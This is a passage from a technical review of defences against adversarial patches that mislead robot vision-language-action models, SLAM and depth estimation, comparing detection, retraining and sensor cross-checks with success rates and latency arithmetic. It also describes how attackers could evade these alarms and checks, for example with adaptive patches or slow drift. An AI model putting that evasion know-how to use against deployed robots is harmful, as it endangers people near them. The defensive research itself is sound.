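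$$\bar h \approx b_0 + \sum_j z_j\, d_j.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average signal at one layer, $b_0$ is a constant offset, $d_j$ is a pattern, called a feature, and $z_j$ is its strength. At most 12 strengths can be nonzero at once in π0.5, the larger of the two control models tested, and at most 6 in SmolVLA, the smaller one. The autoencoder learned its features from runs without patches.

To find the feature that responds to an attack, Horiba and colleagues switched a patch on and off during ten runs, one for each task. They calculated the correlation between each feature's strength and the patch's presence, and chose the feature whose correlation exceeded 0.6 in the most runs.

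Suppressing this feature all the time does great harm. With no patch, it cut π0.5's success rate from 54.4% to 35.2%. The defence therefore includes an alarm, a simple classifier that estimates from the internal signals whether a patch is in view. While the alarm is on, the program changes each signal $h_r$ at the chosen layer to

$$\tilde h_r = h_r - \lambda\, z\, d,$$

where $z$ is the current strength of the chosen feature, $d$ is its pattern and $\lambda$ sets how much of it to subtract. While the alarm is off, the signals pass through unchanged. The best values of $\lambda$ were only 0.2 to 0.3. Subtracting more lowered the success rate, which suggests that the feature also carries information that the model needs.

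The tests used the ten long LIBERO tasks with UADA patches. In the main tests, the patch appeared in either 3 or 10 bursts of ten frames each. The table gives success rates, and each figure from the main tests is based on 500 runs.

| Patch | π0.5, no defence | π0.5, defended | SmolVLA, no defence | SmolVLA, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 54.6% | 41.4% | 36.6% |
| 3 bursts | 46.8% | 49.2% | 18.6% | 19.6% |
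| 10 bursts | 26.0% | 32.4% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| Always visible | 12.4% | 9.0% | 1.8% | 1.6% |

Only one of the gains under attack, from 26.0% to 32.4%, is larger than chance would easily produce in 500 runs. For SmolVLA, the loss without a patch is larger than either gain. The defence didn't help at all when the patch stayed in view, as a printed patch in front of a fixed camera would.

Better detection would not change these results much, because the limit is in what the suppression can repair. When Horiba and colleagues ran the defence with perfect knowledge of when the patch was present, π0.5 succeeded in 52.2% of runs with 3 bursts and 29.2% with 10, close to the results with the real alarm.

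In another test, an ordinary, unoptimised picture of a robot gripper cut π0.5's success rate to 4.4% with 10 bursts, compared with 26.0% under the computed patch. After Horiba and colleagues retrained the alarm on this picture, the defence raised the rate to 33.6%. The retrained alarm also went off in 9.45% of frames without a patch.

Both alarms had learned from the same patch they later had to detect. The UADA alarm detected every square of random noise, but only 5.74% of white squares and 2.17% of black ones. White and black squares are hardly a threat, but the result shows that the alarm responds to a certain look rather than to any foreign object. Horiba and colleagues leave unseen attacks and physical robots to future work, and they did not test an adaptive attack. Because the alarm is a weighted sum of internal signals, an attacker with the model's parameters could easily compute how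 to keep it from going off while still disturbing the robot's movements.

### Retraining the visual encoder

Xu and colleagues proposed a defence along with their attack. It resembles adversarial training for detectors, but the network learns to reproduce its own clean signals instead of correct labels. They keep a copy of the original encoder, $E_0$, and train a new one, $E$, to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\| E(v) - E_0(v) \|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\| E(v \oplus \delta) - E_0(v) \|^2 .$$

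The first term keeps the new encoder's output for a clean image $v$ close to the original encoder's output. The second makes the new encoder's output for the same image with a patch $\delta$ match the original encoder's output for the clean image. The program improves the patch at every training step and restarts it from random noise every 1,000 steps so that the encoder doesn't adapt to one pattern. Since the output stays in the same form, the new encoder fits into the control model without further training and adds no delay.

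OpenVLA's average failure rate under EDPA, the attack used in training, fell from 100% to 65.8%. The new rate ranged from 39.4% on the Spatial tasks to 91.2% on the long ones. With no patch, the failure rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points. Xu and colleagues don't report results for a patch recomputed against the new encoder.

A later attack shows how much that omission matters. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) computed a patch called AGSD that directly maximises the attention it receives from the parts of the network that produce movements. OpenVLA with Xu and colleagues' encoder failed in 96.6% of runs against this patch.

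Zhang and colleagues argue that a defence should protect the model's attention as well as the encoder's output. Their method, SARF, also retrains only the encoder. The model being retrained (the student) receives disturbed images, while a frozen copy (the teacher) receives clean ones. Training penalises the student when the attention it uses to produce movements differs from the teacher's. Two further penalties keep the encoder's features, and the relations between them in areas relevant to the instruction, close to the original. On the Spatial tasks under AGSD, SARF failed in 17.0% of runs, compared with 87.5% without the attention penalty.

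The table gives average failure rates for OpenVLA over the four groups of tasks, so lower is better.

| Patch | No defence | Xu and colleagues | SARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| UADA | 97.3% | 78.3% | 26.8% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% | 26.0% |
| EDPA | 100.0% | 65.8% | 27.4% |
| AGSD | 100.0% | 96.6% | 28.6% |

In the first four rows of the middle column, the group results behind the averages are identical to those in Xu and colleagues' paper, although nearly all the error margins differ. Zhang and colleagues probably copied the results instead of rerunning the older defence, which makes the comparison less direct than it looks.

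Zhang and colleagues tested SARF against an adaptive attack by recomputing the AGSD patch for the retrained model, and the 28.6% comes from that test. This is the best evidence of robustness for any of the three approaches, but the new patch was still optimised to attract the model's attention, which SARF trains the model to keep in place. An attacker could instead target the retrained model with a patch optimised to cause wrong movements, as UADA does. Zhang and colleagues don't describe such a test, and they list adaptive attacks by other teams as future work.

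SARF also worked on a physical arm. With a printed patch, the arm completed its task in 23.0% of trials without a defence, 40.7% with Xu and colleagues' encoder and 65.0% with SARF, compared with 72.0% when there was no patch. These are averages over three tasks with 100 trials each, a much larger physical test than most in this field.

*VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026), a companion paper by two of the same researchers, adds a penalty on how attention moves from one step to the next, because they had noticed that the model tends to stay fixed on a patch once it captures attention. The average failure rate under a recomputed patch was 25.9%, and the rate fell most on the long tasks, from 56.8% with SARF to 51.4%. Yin and Zhang report the same failure rates for the undefended models as Zhang and colleagues do, so the two papers are not independent evidence of how strong the attack is.

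### From a fixed table to a moving viewpoint

A navigation model of this type also combines an image with an instruction, and a patch could capture its attention in the same way. However, its camera moves with the robot, whereas the version of OpenVLA in these tests receives images from one fixed camera. This difference affects RECLAIM the most, because RECLAIM averages attention at fixed places in the image and remembers suspicious boxes by their position there. If a robot whose camera has a 90-degree field of view turns by 30 degrees, an object in the centre of the image moves by more than a quarter of the image's width. The remembered repair would then cover a piece of wall or a doorway and leave the patch visible.

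Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that this could be a serious problem. When they removed the memory and the 20-step hold, and had RECLAIM choose a new repair at every step, success under UADA dropped from 52.92% to 4.17%. Keeping the repair steady seems to matter more than anything else in the method. A moving robot would have to carry the repair from frame to frame using its depth camera and its own motion, which is untested for RECLAIM, as it is for the patch removers.

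The missing arm should matter less. A robot crossing a room usually has no part of itself in view, so $G_i$ has nothing to discount. Without that discount, RECLAIM's success rate on the table-top tasks fell by 2.5 points to 50.42%, although it fell by 11.67 points on the Goal tasks. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) compares the arm's measured position with its apparent position in the image, so its method would need something else to compare when no arm is in view.

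The attacks may also change. Xu and colleagues noticed that patches computed against these models tend to look like robot arms, and suggest that the encoders have overfitted to arms because nearly every training image contains one. This would fit the damage done by the plain picture of a gripper. A navigation model trained on views of rooms and corridors probably wouldn't be oversensitive to arms, but it could be to whatever dominates its own training images, such as doorways. An encoder retrained against arm-like patches might give a navigation model little protection.

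Retraining is otherwise the easiest of the three approaches to transfer. Xu and colleagues' version needs only the original encoder, a program that computes patches, and clean images of the robot's surroundings. It makes no assumption about where the patch will appear, so it remains valid when the camera turns. The training images would have to show patches at the sizes and angles a robot encounters along a route, from a few pixels when seen from across a hall to a large part of the view when seen from beside a door.

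Detect and Suppress gave modest gains when the patch appeared in short bursts, which suits navigation better than tabletop manipulation because a robot that drives past a poster sees it only briefly. In the tests, however, the bursts ended on schedule whatever the robot arm did. A patch that draws a navigating robot towards itself would stay in view, and the defence didn't help when exposure was constant.

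Long routes are another difficulty. The retrained encoders failed most often on the long LIBERO tasks, while RECLAIM did equally badly on the Long and Spatial tasks under UADA, with 38.33% success on each. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the long tasks allow up to 520 steps, about as many as the 500 in the standard object search. But each long task takes place in one scene with the same few objects in view, whereas the rooms, lighting and relevant objects change as a robot searches a home.

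These defences also cannot be used on some navigation agents. MapGPT, one of the agents that Li, Jiang and colleagues attacked, can use GPT-4V, whose operator provides the model's answers but not its parameters or attention. A robot builder could not retrain such a model's encoder or suppress a feature inside it, and RECLAIM could not measure its attention.

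## Checking the camera against the robot's own motion and other sensors

An adversarial patch changes the camera image but not the readings from the robot's joints, wheels or inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and turning. If the image and these readings indicate different positions or movements, one of them is wrong, and a program can raise an alarm without prior examples of patches. The check works only for things that both the camera and another sensor can measure, which is a serious limit for a robot looking for a particular object.

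### Locating a robot arm in two ways

The most developed version of this check protects robot arms. Wang, Xu and Li studied patches that disrupt vision-language-action models across many tasks, and found that all the patches distort the model's internal representation of the arm. The UADA patch, for example, produces signals at its own location like those of a second arm. Another attack, VLA-Hijack, weakens the signals from the real arm. Their defence therefore locates the arm separately from the joint sensors and from the model's visual signals, and measures the distance between the two locations.

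For the first answer, a program takes the manufacturer's 3D shapes of the wrist, palm and gripper and picks points on their surfaces. It uses the joint angles to calculate where each point is in space, and the camera's calibration to calculate where it should appear in the image. The model's visual encoder divides the image into squares, and the program marks every square that contains any of these points. RECLAIM uses similar geometry, but only to discount attention that is due to the arm.

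The second answer comes from the encoder, which turns each square $k$ into a list of numbers, $z_k$. Using 1,000 clean frames for each group of tasks, Wang, Xu and Li calculated the average list for squares that show the arm, $\mu_R$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_R$, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance then measures how unlike the arm a new square is:

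$$D_R(z_k) = (z_k - \mu_R)^{\top}\, \Sigma_R^{-1}\, (z_k - \mu_R).$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures each difference relative to how much that number normally varies, whereas an ordinary distance treats all the numbers alike. Suppose two of the numbers vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with a standard deviation of 2. A difference of 1 in the first number adds 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, while the same difference in the second adds only 0.25.

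The program calculates the same distance, $D_B$, for squares that show the background. The difference $D_B - D_R$ is high where a square looks more like the arm than like the background. The program converts these differences into weights $\pi_k$ that add up to 1, and calculates the discrepancy

$$D_{PV} = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k \, \min_{j \in M} \|p_k - p_j\|^2}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the centre of square $k$, and $M$ is the set of squares where the joint sensors place the arm. If all the weight is on the arm, the discrepancy is zero. If a patch ten squares from the arm attracts half the weight, the discrepancy is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 10^2}$, or about 7 squares.

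### From the alarm to a corrected movement

If the discrepancy exceeds a threshold, the program looks for the cause. It calculates which pixels influence $D_{PV}$ most, averaging over 16 copies of the image with different random noise. It leaves out the squares that belong to the arm, ranks the others by influence and blocks them one by one, starting with the most influential, so that the encoder can't use them. It recalculates the discrepancy after blocking each square and stops when the discrepancy falls below the threshold or the number of blocked squares reaches a limit. The control model then computes the movement from the remaining squares, without retraining.

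Wang, Xu and Li set the threshold using clean images with squares of random noise pasted in, rather than adversarial patches. They chose a value that gave an alarm on fewer than 5% of these images. In simulated tasks, the check detected 97.8% of attacked frames for OpenVLA and 93.8% for a second control model, π0. It gave false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean frames, respectively.

Several image-only detectors did nearly as well as Wang, Xu and Li's method on computed patches, but not on a natural-looking picture of a second robot arm. Wang, Xu and Li measured how often each detector gives an attacked frame a higher score than a clean one, where guessing gives 0.5. For this picture with OpenVLA, their method reached 0.974. The best of the five image-only detectors reached 0.781, and Jedi, which looks for busy texture, reached 0.501.

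The table gives the share of simulated runs in which the arm completed its task, averaged over four groups of 100 runs.

| Attack | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, defended | π0, no defence | π0, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.00% | 68.00% | 92.00% | 91.75% |
| VLA-Hijack | 2.00% | 62.25% | 21.25% | 89.25% |
| EDPA | 0.25% | 62.00% | 81.50% | 92.25% |
| Picture of a second arm | 4.00% | 60.25% | 45.25% | 83.00% |

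The defence raised OpenVLA's success rate under UADA from 0% to 64.25%. RECLAIM's success rate was about 11 points lower under the same type of attack and similar on clean images, though the two defences were tested in different runs.

The physical test used a WidowX arm that had to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack and in 5 of 20 with a UPA patch. With the defence, the program detected the attack in all 20 trials and the arm completed 16. The improvement is too large to attribute to chance, but the test covered only one task and one attack. Wang, Xu and Li call the method lightweight but give no running time. The check should add little computation on a clean frame, but each alarm requires 16 gradient calculations and another run of the encoder for every blocked square.

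### Patches that leave the robot's own image intact

Wang, Xu and Li also tested attackers who know about the check. They recomputed UADA patches for OpenVLA with a penalty either for changing the signals from the arm or for raising $D_{PV}$. With a small penalty, the patch still made the arm fail but set off the alarm, while with a large one it avoided the alarm but did little more harm than random noise. Putting the patch next to the arm didn't hide it either, as the detection score stayed above 0.90 for every attack even when the patch was less than three squares away.

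These results are encouraging, but all these attackers started from a patch that disturbs the arm's representation. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that a patch could change how the model perceives an object without affecting the arm, and their check would miss it. Chen, Tu and colleagues put such a patch on a television, where it hid an object without affecting the robot's image of itself.

The check also relies on accurate calibration. In simulation, it could distinguish most frames taken with the camera turned by 5 degrees from normal ones, with a score of about 0.95. This is useful for finding a camera that has been knocked out of place, but a robot that shifts its camera by bumping into a door frame could set off a false alarm.

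### Wrong estimates of the robot's motion

Even with no arm in view, a wheeled robot can estimate its motion from the changes between successive images, a method called visual odometry. Many robots use it as part of SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which builds a map while tracking the robot's position on it. If the motion estimate is wrong, the robot puts everything it sees afterwards in the wrong place on the map.

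In *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022) put a patch the size of a huge billboard on a building in a simulated city. The patch filled 22% of a drone's camera image on average. On routes they hadn't used to compute the patch, the estimated position after 10 metres was off by 61% of the distance travelled, compared with about 26% without the patch. A smaller patch that filled 7.5% of the image raised the error only to 31%.

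When the drone then steered by these estimates for 45 metres, the error was 71% with the patch and about 63% without it, so the patch added little to the error of a closed-loop system that was already unreliable. In recordings from a real drone in an indoor arena, a digitally inserted patch raised the error from about 15% to 19% over a 1.56-metre flight.

Wheel sensors and a gyroscope, which measures turning, could expose such errors. Suppose the images imply that a robot turned 15 degrees while driving one metre, but its gyroscope measured 1 degree. The difference is far larger than a working gyroscope's normal error over a few seconds. Comparing only speeds would miss this attack, because Nemcovsky and colleagues' patch could distort only the estimated direction of travel and turning. They gave the odometry program the true length of each movement, which they argue a vehicle can estimate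 from its velocity.

The comparison has to cover short periods because inertial errors accumulate. A constant accelerometer error of 0.05 metres per second squared causes a position error of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.05 \times 10^2 = 2.5$ metres after ten seconds. An attacker could stay within the check's tolerance by distorting the camera's motion estimate slowly. An error of half a degree per second would pass a check that allows one degree per second, but would turn the estimated heading by 30 degrees in a minute. A second comparison over a longer period could catch this if the gyroscope drifts more slowly than half a degree per second.

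Other attacks on SLAM have caused much larger errors. In *Adversary is on the Road*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid patterns of nearly identical dots in ordinary-looking posters. Visual SLAM tracks distinctive points from frame to frame and mixes up points that look alike. Chen and colleagues report localisation errors of up to 713%, which they blame partly on the lack of a step to verify the tracked points. Their defence looks for abnormal texture in the image and doesn't use other sensors.

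To study false localisation attacks on camera-guided drones, Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) projected a moving pattern onto a screen in front of a stationary camera. After 30 seconds, the program ORB-SLAM3 estimated that the camera had moved by as much as 252 metres. On a stationary wheeled robot, the wheel sensors would have measured no movement. In a simulated flight, the false estimates sent a drone about 70 metres below its starting point. It had started on the floor, so a real drone would have crashed almost immediately. Ebine and colleagues recommend adding an inertial sensor or LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, but they didn't test either. They also note that LiDAR's weight makes it less suitable for drones.

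### A cross-check tested along a route

Checking one motion sensor against another is an established idea, and Li and colleagues include it in their survey of defences for embodied AI. The closest test to a navigating robot under attack is in *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), where the attacker fires a laser at a vehicle's LiDAR to insert false points into its scans, rather than using a printed patch. Both attacks corrupt a sensor that measures the surroundings without affecting the inertial sensor, so the same check could apply to both.

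The defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the motion that SLAM estimates with the motion that the inertial and wheel sensors measure:

$$D = w_{\text{ori}}\, E_{\text{orientation}} + w_{\text{speed}}\, E_{\text{speed}}.$$

The first error term covers direction, the second covers speed, and the weights $w$ set how much each counts. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the vehicle discards the SLAM position and switches to dead reckoning, which adds its measured movements to the last trusted position. When the attack ends, the program restarts SLAM and joins the new track to the old one.

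Nagata and colleagues tuned the check on one course and tested it in simulation on another. There, 96% of its alarms were correct, and it caught 97% of the errors that the attack caused. Switching to dead reckoning also kept the position error from growing sharply. The share of correct alarms would be lower on ordinary routes, where attacks are rare. The researchers tested the attack with real sensors indoors but tested the defence only in simulation. They also found it hard to choose good weights without knowing the course in advance, which would be a problem for a robot in an unfamiliar building.

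Their experiments also suggest that combining sensors isn't enough by itself. Two of the three SLAM programs they attacked already merge laser and inertial data into a single position estimate. The attack still pushed the estimate at least 3 metres off in nearly 100% of the runs with real sensor data. In a merged estimate, false data from one sensor can outweigh correct data from another. ISD-SLAM detects the attack because it keeps a separate inertial estimate for comparison. Adding an inertial sensor, as Ebine and colleagues advise, may therefore help only if the program also keeps a separate inertial estimate to compare against.

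An attacker can also interfere with the inertial sensor. *SoK* (2022), a survey of sensor attacks on robotic vehicles, describes how sound can make the tiny moving parts of an inertial sensor resonate and produce false readings, in one case from 37.58 metres away. This attack requires more equipment than printing a patch, but it might make the robot distrust a good camera image.

### How accurate an alarm must be

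Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, asked how good an attack detector has to be before it helps a robot. In visual place recognition, a robot compares its current image with stored images from known positions and takes the best match's position as its own. The researchers simulated a detector's alarms at chosen error rates, rather than building a detector, and measured the effect on the robot's position estimates along recorded routes through an office and a campus.

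The robot can travel at two speeds. In each stretch of the route, an attacker corrupts 70% of the images at one speed and 10% at the other, and the robot isn't told which speed is attacked more. After ten alarms, it tries each speed for ten images and continues at the one that produced fewer alarms. The speeds stand for any choice a robot could make in response to an attack, such as changing its route or switching to another sensor.

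A detector that caught 75% of the attacks and gave false alarms on 25% of clean images roughly halved the average error. In the office, for example, it fell from 0.83 to 0.42 metres with one recognition method. A detector with rates of 50% and 50% gave no improvement. The arithmetic explains why a mediocre detector can still help. Over ten images, the 75% detector gives an average of 3 alarms at the safer speed,

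$$10 \times (0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9 \times 0.25) = 3,$$

and 6 at the other. The 50% detector gives 5 at both speeds, so the robot learns nothing from it.

The largest error hardly changed. With the same recognition method in the office, it stayed at 34.67 metres even when the detector caught 95% of attacks, since one missed attack can produce it. A robot that trusted the resulting position estimate could turn into the wrong corridor. Measuring the distance travelled from its wheels could prevent this, because a match 30 metres away can't be right if the robot has driven only half a metre since its last reliable position. Malone and colleagues didn't test such a check.

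The 75% figure is only a rough target for printed patches. Malone and colleagues altered the numbers that the recognition network extracted from each image, not the images themselves, and drew each attack independently of the others. A real poster affects every image in which it is visible, and slowing down would only keep it in view longer.

### Distance from one camera or two

Some robots have no depth sensor and use a neural network to estimate distance from a single image. In *APARATE*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) computed patches that make a car or cyclist seem to be at a different distance or disappear from the depth estimate. In driving photographs with digitally inserted patches, the attack affected up to 99% of the object's area. They reported an average error of over 14 metres, but this figure is rough because they measured closeness on a scale from 0 to 1 and converted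 it to metres by assuming a range of 100 metres. Cleaning the images with simple JPEG compression reduced the error on that scale from 0.55 to between 0.15 and 0.23.

A robot could check such an estimate by driving forward. If an object looks $w_1$ pixels wide, and $w_2$ pixels wide after the robot has driven a distance $d$ straight towards it, its distance at the start was

$$Z = d \cdot \frac{w_2}{w_2 - w_1}.$$

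If a cabinet's width in the image grows from 150 to 200 pixels as the robot drives half a metre towards it, the cabinet was 2 metres away at the start. If the depth network had estimated 4 metres and been right, the width would have grown only to about 171 pixels. The width measurement also comes from the camera, but a patch computed to fool a depth network doesn't have to change where the cabinet's edges appear. This check is untested against patches like APARATE.

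A second camera offers limited protection because both cameras see the same pattern. A stereo system finds the same point in the left and right images and measures how far it shifts between them. The distance is $Z = fB/s$, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the gap between the cameras and $s$ is the shift. With a focal length of 500 pixels and cameras 6 centimetres apart, a point 2 metres away shifts by 15 pixels. If the surface has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 10 and 20 pixels match just as well, giving distances of 3 and 1.5 metres.

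According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), this weakness affects both traditional stereo algorithms and neural networks. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, a driving system estimated that part of the car was closer than it was, which was enough to trigger braking. An ordinary fence can cause the same kind of error.

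The researchers also developed two countermeasures. For traditional algorithms, they added a step that recognises repeated patterns and stops the program from choosing a wrong match. For neural networks, they changed the model so that it responds differently to such patterns, instead of training it on more examples. They tested the approach in simulation and on a real vehicle, but the university's account gives no success rates for the attack or the countermeasures.

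A repeated pattern alone doesn't always fool a stereo network. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a patch with a simple repeated pattern gave an estimated distance of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. The network may have used the patch's surroundings to find the right match. An attacker can overcome this by optimising the pattern's spacing or covering more of the object. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes textures that cover whole objects and are computed to be consistent in both views. They misled stereo networks and disrupted the driving system Baidu Apollo in tests, but transferred less well to a network that refines its estimate repeatedly.

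A stereo camera can fail even when one of its two views is clean. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a test in which a scratched glass cover over one side of a commercial stereo camera made the combined depth wrong. The attacker has to touch the robot, but the result resembles that of merging laser and inertial data, because the camera combined its two inputs without checking one against the other.

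A LiDAR would be a more independent check on the camera, because it measures distance by timing its own light pulses instead of matching patterns. Guesmi and colleagues note that LiDAR is expensive and gives sparse data, which matters for a small household robot.

### Sensors that measure shape but cannot name an object

Even a perfect distance sensor can't identify the objects it measures. A television and a framed painting, for example, are both flat rectangles on a wall. Chen, Tu and colleagues attacked an agent whose depth camera could still measure the patched television's shape. Only the colour camera supplied labels, so comparing the two sensors would not have revealed the attack.

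A depth camera is more useful against a patch that imitates an object. If the detector finds a sofa where the depth camera measures a flat wall, the robot can reject the detection. It can't reject a false television on the same evidence, since a real one would be flat too. An attacker who knew about this check could make the patch imitate a flat object, or stick it on a box about the size of a sofa.

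## Delay, false alarms and lasting errors over a whole run

Most tests of these defences use single images or short tasks. A robot crossing a building has to process thousands of images in real time, without repeated false alarms about ordinary posters. Sometimes its defence will react late, and the robot then has to continue from wherever it ended up because of the patch.

### How far a robot travels before it reacts

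When an obstacle comes into view, a robot keeps driving while its computer processes the image, and then needs more distance to brake. At speed $v$, with latency $t$ and braking rate $a$, it stops after

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A robot moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared travels 0.25 metres while braking. RECLAIM, which repairs the camera image before a robot arm's control model receives it, takes 548.9 milliseconds per step on average. With this delay, the moving robot would travel 0.55 metres before it began to brake, and 0.80 metres in total. The same control model takes 265 milliseconds without a defence, which would reduce the total to 0.52 metres.

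The average combines steps with very different delays. Zhu and colleagues measured 263 milliseconds for ordinary steps but 5.85 seconds for the full search for a patch, which RECLAIM makes every 20 steps. A robot that kept driving during a full search would need 6.1 metres to stop. In their simulated tests, the patch was in view from the start of each run, when RECLAIM makes its first full search. But a moving robot could come upon a patch just after a full search. The next search would then begin after 19 ordinary steps, or about 5 seconds, and the robot would make its first repaired movement almost 11 seconds after the patch appeared.

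Solving the formula for speed gives the fastest a robot may drive if it can count on $D$ metres of clear floor ahead:

$$v = a\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \tfrac{2D}{a}} - t\right).$$

With 2 metres of clear floor, the speed limit is 2.3 metres per second for the undefended model, 1.9 at RECLAIM's average delay, and 0.34 during a full search, which is the slowest step. A designer who used the average delay would allow nearly six times the limit for a full search.

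These limits apply only if the robot brakes on information that has passed through the defence. The object-search agent that Chen and colleagues attacked detects obstacles with its depth camera, so an engineer could connect that camera directly to the brakes and let the defence process the colour image more slowly. A slow defence would then delay object labels rather than cause collisions. At 1 metre per second, a robot with a six-second delay could leave a room before its detector reported a television there.

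The robot could also stand still while it computes, as it in effect does in simulators. At the speeds Zhu and colleagues measured, the computing for a 500-step search would take 2.2 minutes with no defence and 4.6 minutes with RECLAIM. With the patch removers PAD and APEX, it would take 20 and 52 minutes respectively.

### Published running times

The table gives measured times and the stopping distance each would cause at 1 metre per second. The rows for the RTX 4090, a fast desktop graphics card, include the control model. The PatchBlock rows cover only the filter, and the last three rows come from face recognition on very small images.

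| Defence | Time | Hardware | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 s | RTX 4090 | 0.52 m |
| RECLAIM, average step | 0.55 s | RTX 4090 | 0.80 m |
| RECLAIM, full search | 5.85 s | RTX 4090 | 6.10 m |
| PAD, faster version | 2.42 s | RTX 4090 | 2.67 m |
| APEX | 6.26 s | RTX 4090 | 6.51 m |
| PatchBlock, finding people | 0.78 s | Jetson Orin | 1.03 m |
| PatchBlock, finding people | 1.38 s | Jetson Orin Nano | 1.63 m |
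| SAC | 0.026 s | RTX 3090 Ti | 0.28 m |
| PatchZero | 0.012 s | RTX 3090 Ti | 0.26 m |
| Rein-EAD, one view | 0.012 s | RTX 3090 Ti | 0.26 m |

A defence's running time depends on its code as well as its method. Zhu and colleagues rewrote PAD's calculation of mutual information, which reduced its time on the first frame from 8.28 seconds to 0.08 seconds with identical results. They estimate that the original version would have taken 10.6 seconds per step. Similar rewrites might also speed up some of the other slow defences.

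Most robots carry weaker computers than these. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that three image classifiers ran roughly 3 to 9 times slower on two Jetson robot computers than on a laptop with a powerful graphics card. OpenVLA, the control model in Zhu and colleagues' tests, uses 14.4 gigabytes of graphics memory, and PAD or APEX adds more than 4, so even the laptop's 16 gigabytes would not hold either combination. Energy use also matters for battery-powered robots, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate that Jedi, a remover that looks for busy texture, uses about three times as much energy per batch of images as PatchBlock.

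Retraining avoids most of these problems, and PBCAT and SARF should add no delay. Ad_YOLO+ takes 56 milliseconds per image, which gives a stopping distance of 0.31 metres. PatchCleanser takes 672 milliseconds, which would give 0.92 metres.

Lu and colleagues give no running time for CertVLA, which certifies a robot arm's movements, but it can be estimated roughly. With 64 masks, each check takes at least 64 runs of the control model. At OpenVLA's 265 milliseconds per run, 64 consecutive runs would take about 17 seconds. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version, predicts eight movements at once, enough for 0.4 seconds of motion. To keep the arm moving without a pause, the computer would have to finish all 64 runs within that time, either by taking about 6 milliseconds per run or by doing many runs in parallel.

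### Time spent taking extra views

Rein-EAD, which moves the camera to get better views, needs little computing time. Yang and colleagues measured 11.5 milliseconds per view, or about 0.18 seconds for the maximum of 16 views. This excludes movement, which would take most of the time on a real robot. The two-metre drive to see an object from 60 degrees further round takes about 2 seconds at a steady 1 metre per second. If the robot stopped for each of 16 evenly spaced views, it would never reach that speed, and the drive would take about 8 seconds with acceleration and braking at 2 metres per second squared. A faster network would barely shorten this time, but using fewer views would, as would taking pictures without stopping if the camera can avoid motion blur.

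### False alarms over a whole run

Suppose an alarm wrongly goes off on 1% of clean frames and the robot processes 10 frames a second. A one-minute run has 600 frames, so it averages 6 false alarms. If false alarms are independent across frames, the chance of at least one is $1-0.99^{600}$, or 99.8%.

A designer could make the robot wait for three alarms in a row before reacting. If frames are independent, the chance of three consecutive false alarms is one in a million at any given point and about 0.06% over the minute. Waiting for two more frames adds 0.2 seconds, in which a robot moving at 1 metre per second covers another 20 centimetres.

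False alarms in consecutive frames are correlated, because a poster that sets off the alarm is usually still in view a tenth of a second later. Suppose the overall rate is still 1%, but after one false alarm the next frame has a 90% chance of another. The chance of three in a row during the minute is then about 39%, compared with 0.06% if frames were independent. Requiring ten in a row would only lower the chance to about 21%, and the robot would react 0.9 seconds after the first alarm.

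Published alarms have rates of this order. At 10 frames a second, the arm-position check that Wang, Xu and Li tested would raise about 10 false alarms a minute with OpenVLA and 5 with π0, based on their measured rates. The alarm that Horiba and colleagues retrained on a picture of a gripper would go off about 57 times a minute.

These tests are too small to show that a detector raises false alarms rarely enough for daily use. An eight-hour day at 10 frames a second has 288,000 frames, so limiting false alarms to one a day requires a rate of about 0.0003% per frame. Wang, Xu and Li's comparison of detectors used 280 clean frames for each of four groups of tasks, 1,120 in total. Even if a detector had raised no false alarms on any of them, and the frames were independent, the result would only show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.27%.

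CertVLA handles clustered failures better because it calibrates on whole runs, limiting the share of clean runs with at least one failed check, however the failures cluster. But Lu and colleagues set that limit at half of all clean runs, which is far too high if every failed check stops the robot. To guarantee a limit of 1%, they would need to calibrate on at least 99 clean runs and would usually have to loosen the threshold. The guarantee also depends on future runs resembling the calibration runs, which is doubtful for a robot entering an unfamiliar building.

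False alarms also affect how people treat real ones. Suppose a robot processes 10 frames per second and meets one patch in 1,000 hours of driving, and the patch stays in view for 10 seconds. At a 1% false-alarm rate, those hours produce about 360,000 false alarms. If the alarm catches 97% of attacked frames, there are 97 real alarms, so only about one alarm in 3,700 is real.

### What to do when the alarm goes off

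None of the three robot-arm defences that check for a patch at run time stops the arm when its remedy fails. RECLAIM then lets the control model act on the original image, while Wang, Xu and Li's check lets it act on a partly blocked one.

CertVLA falls back on the masked prediction with the lowest recorded disagreement. The program stops checking a mask at its first failed comparison, so the recorded score may leave out much larger disagreements. The patch could therefore still control the movement that CertVLA picks.

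Continuing a run after an alarm makes sense when most alarms are false and the remedy does little harm. With Wang, Xu and Li's defence on, the success rate without an attack changed by at most 3 percentage points in any group of tasks. A wrongly blocked square hides a small part of the arm's view.

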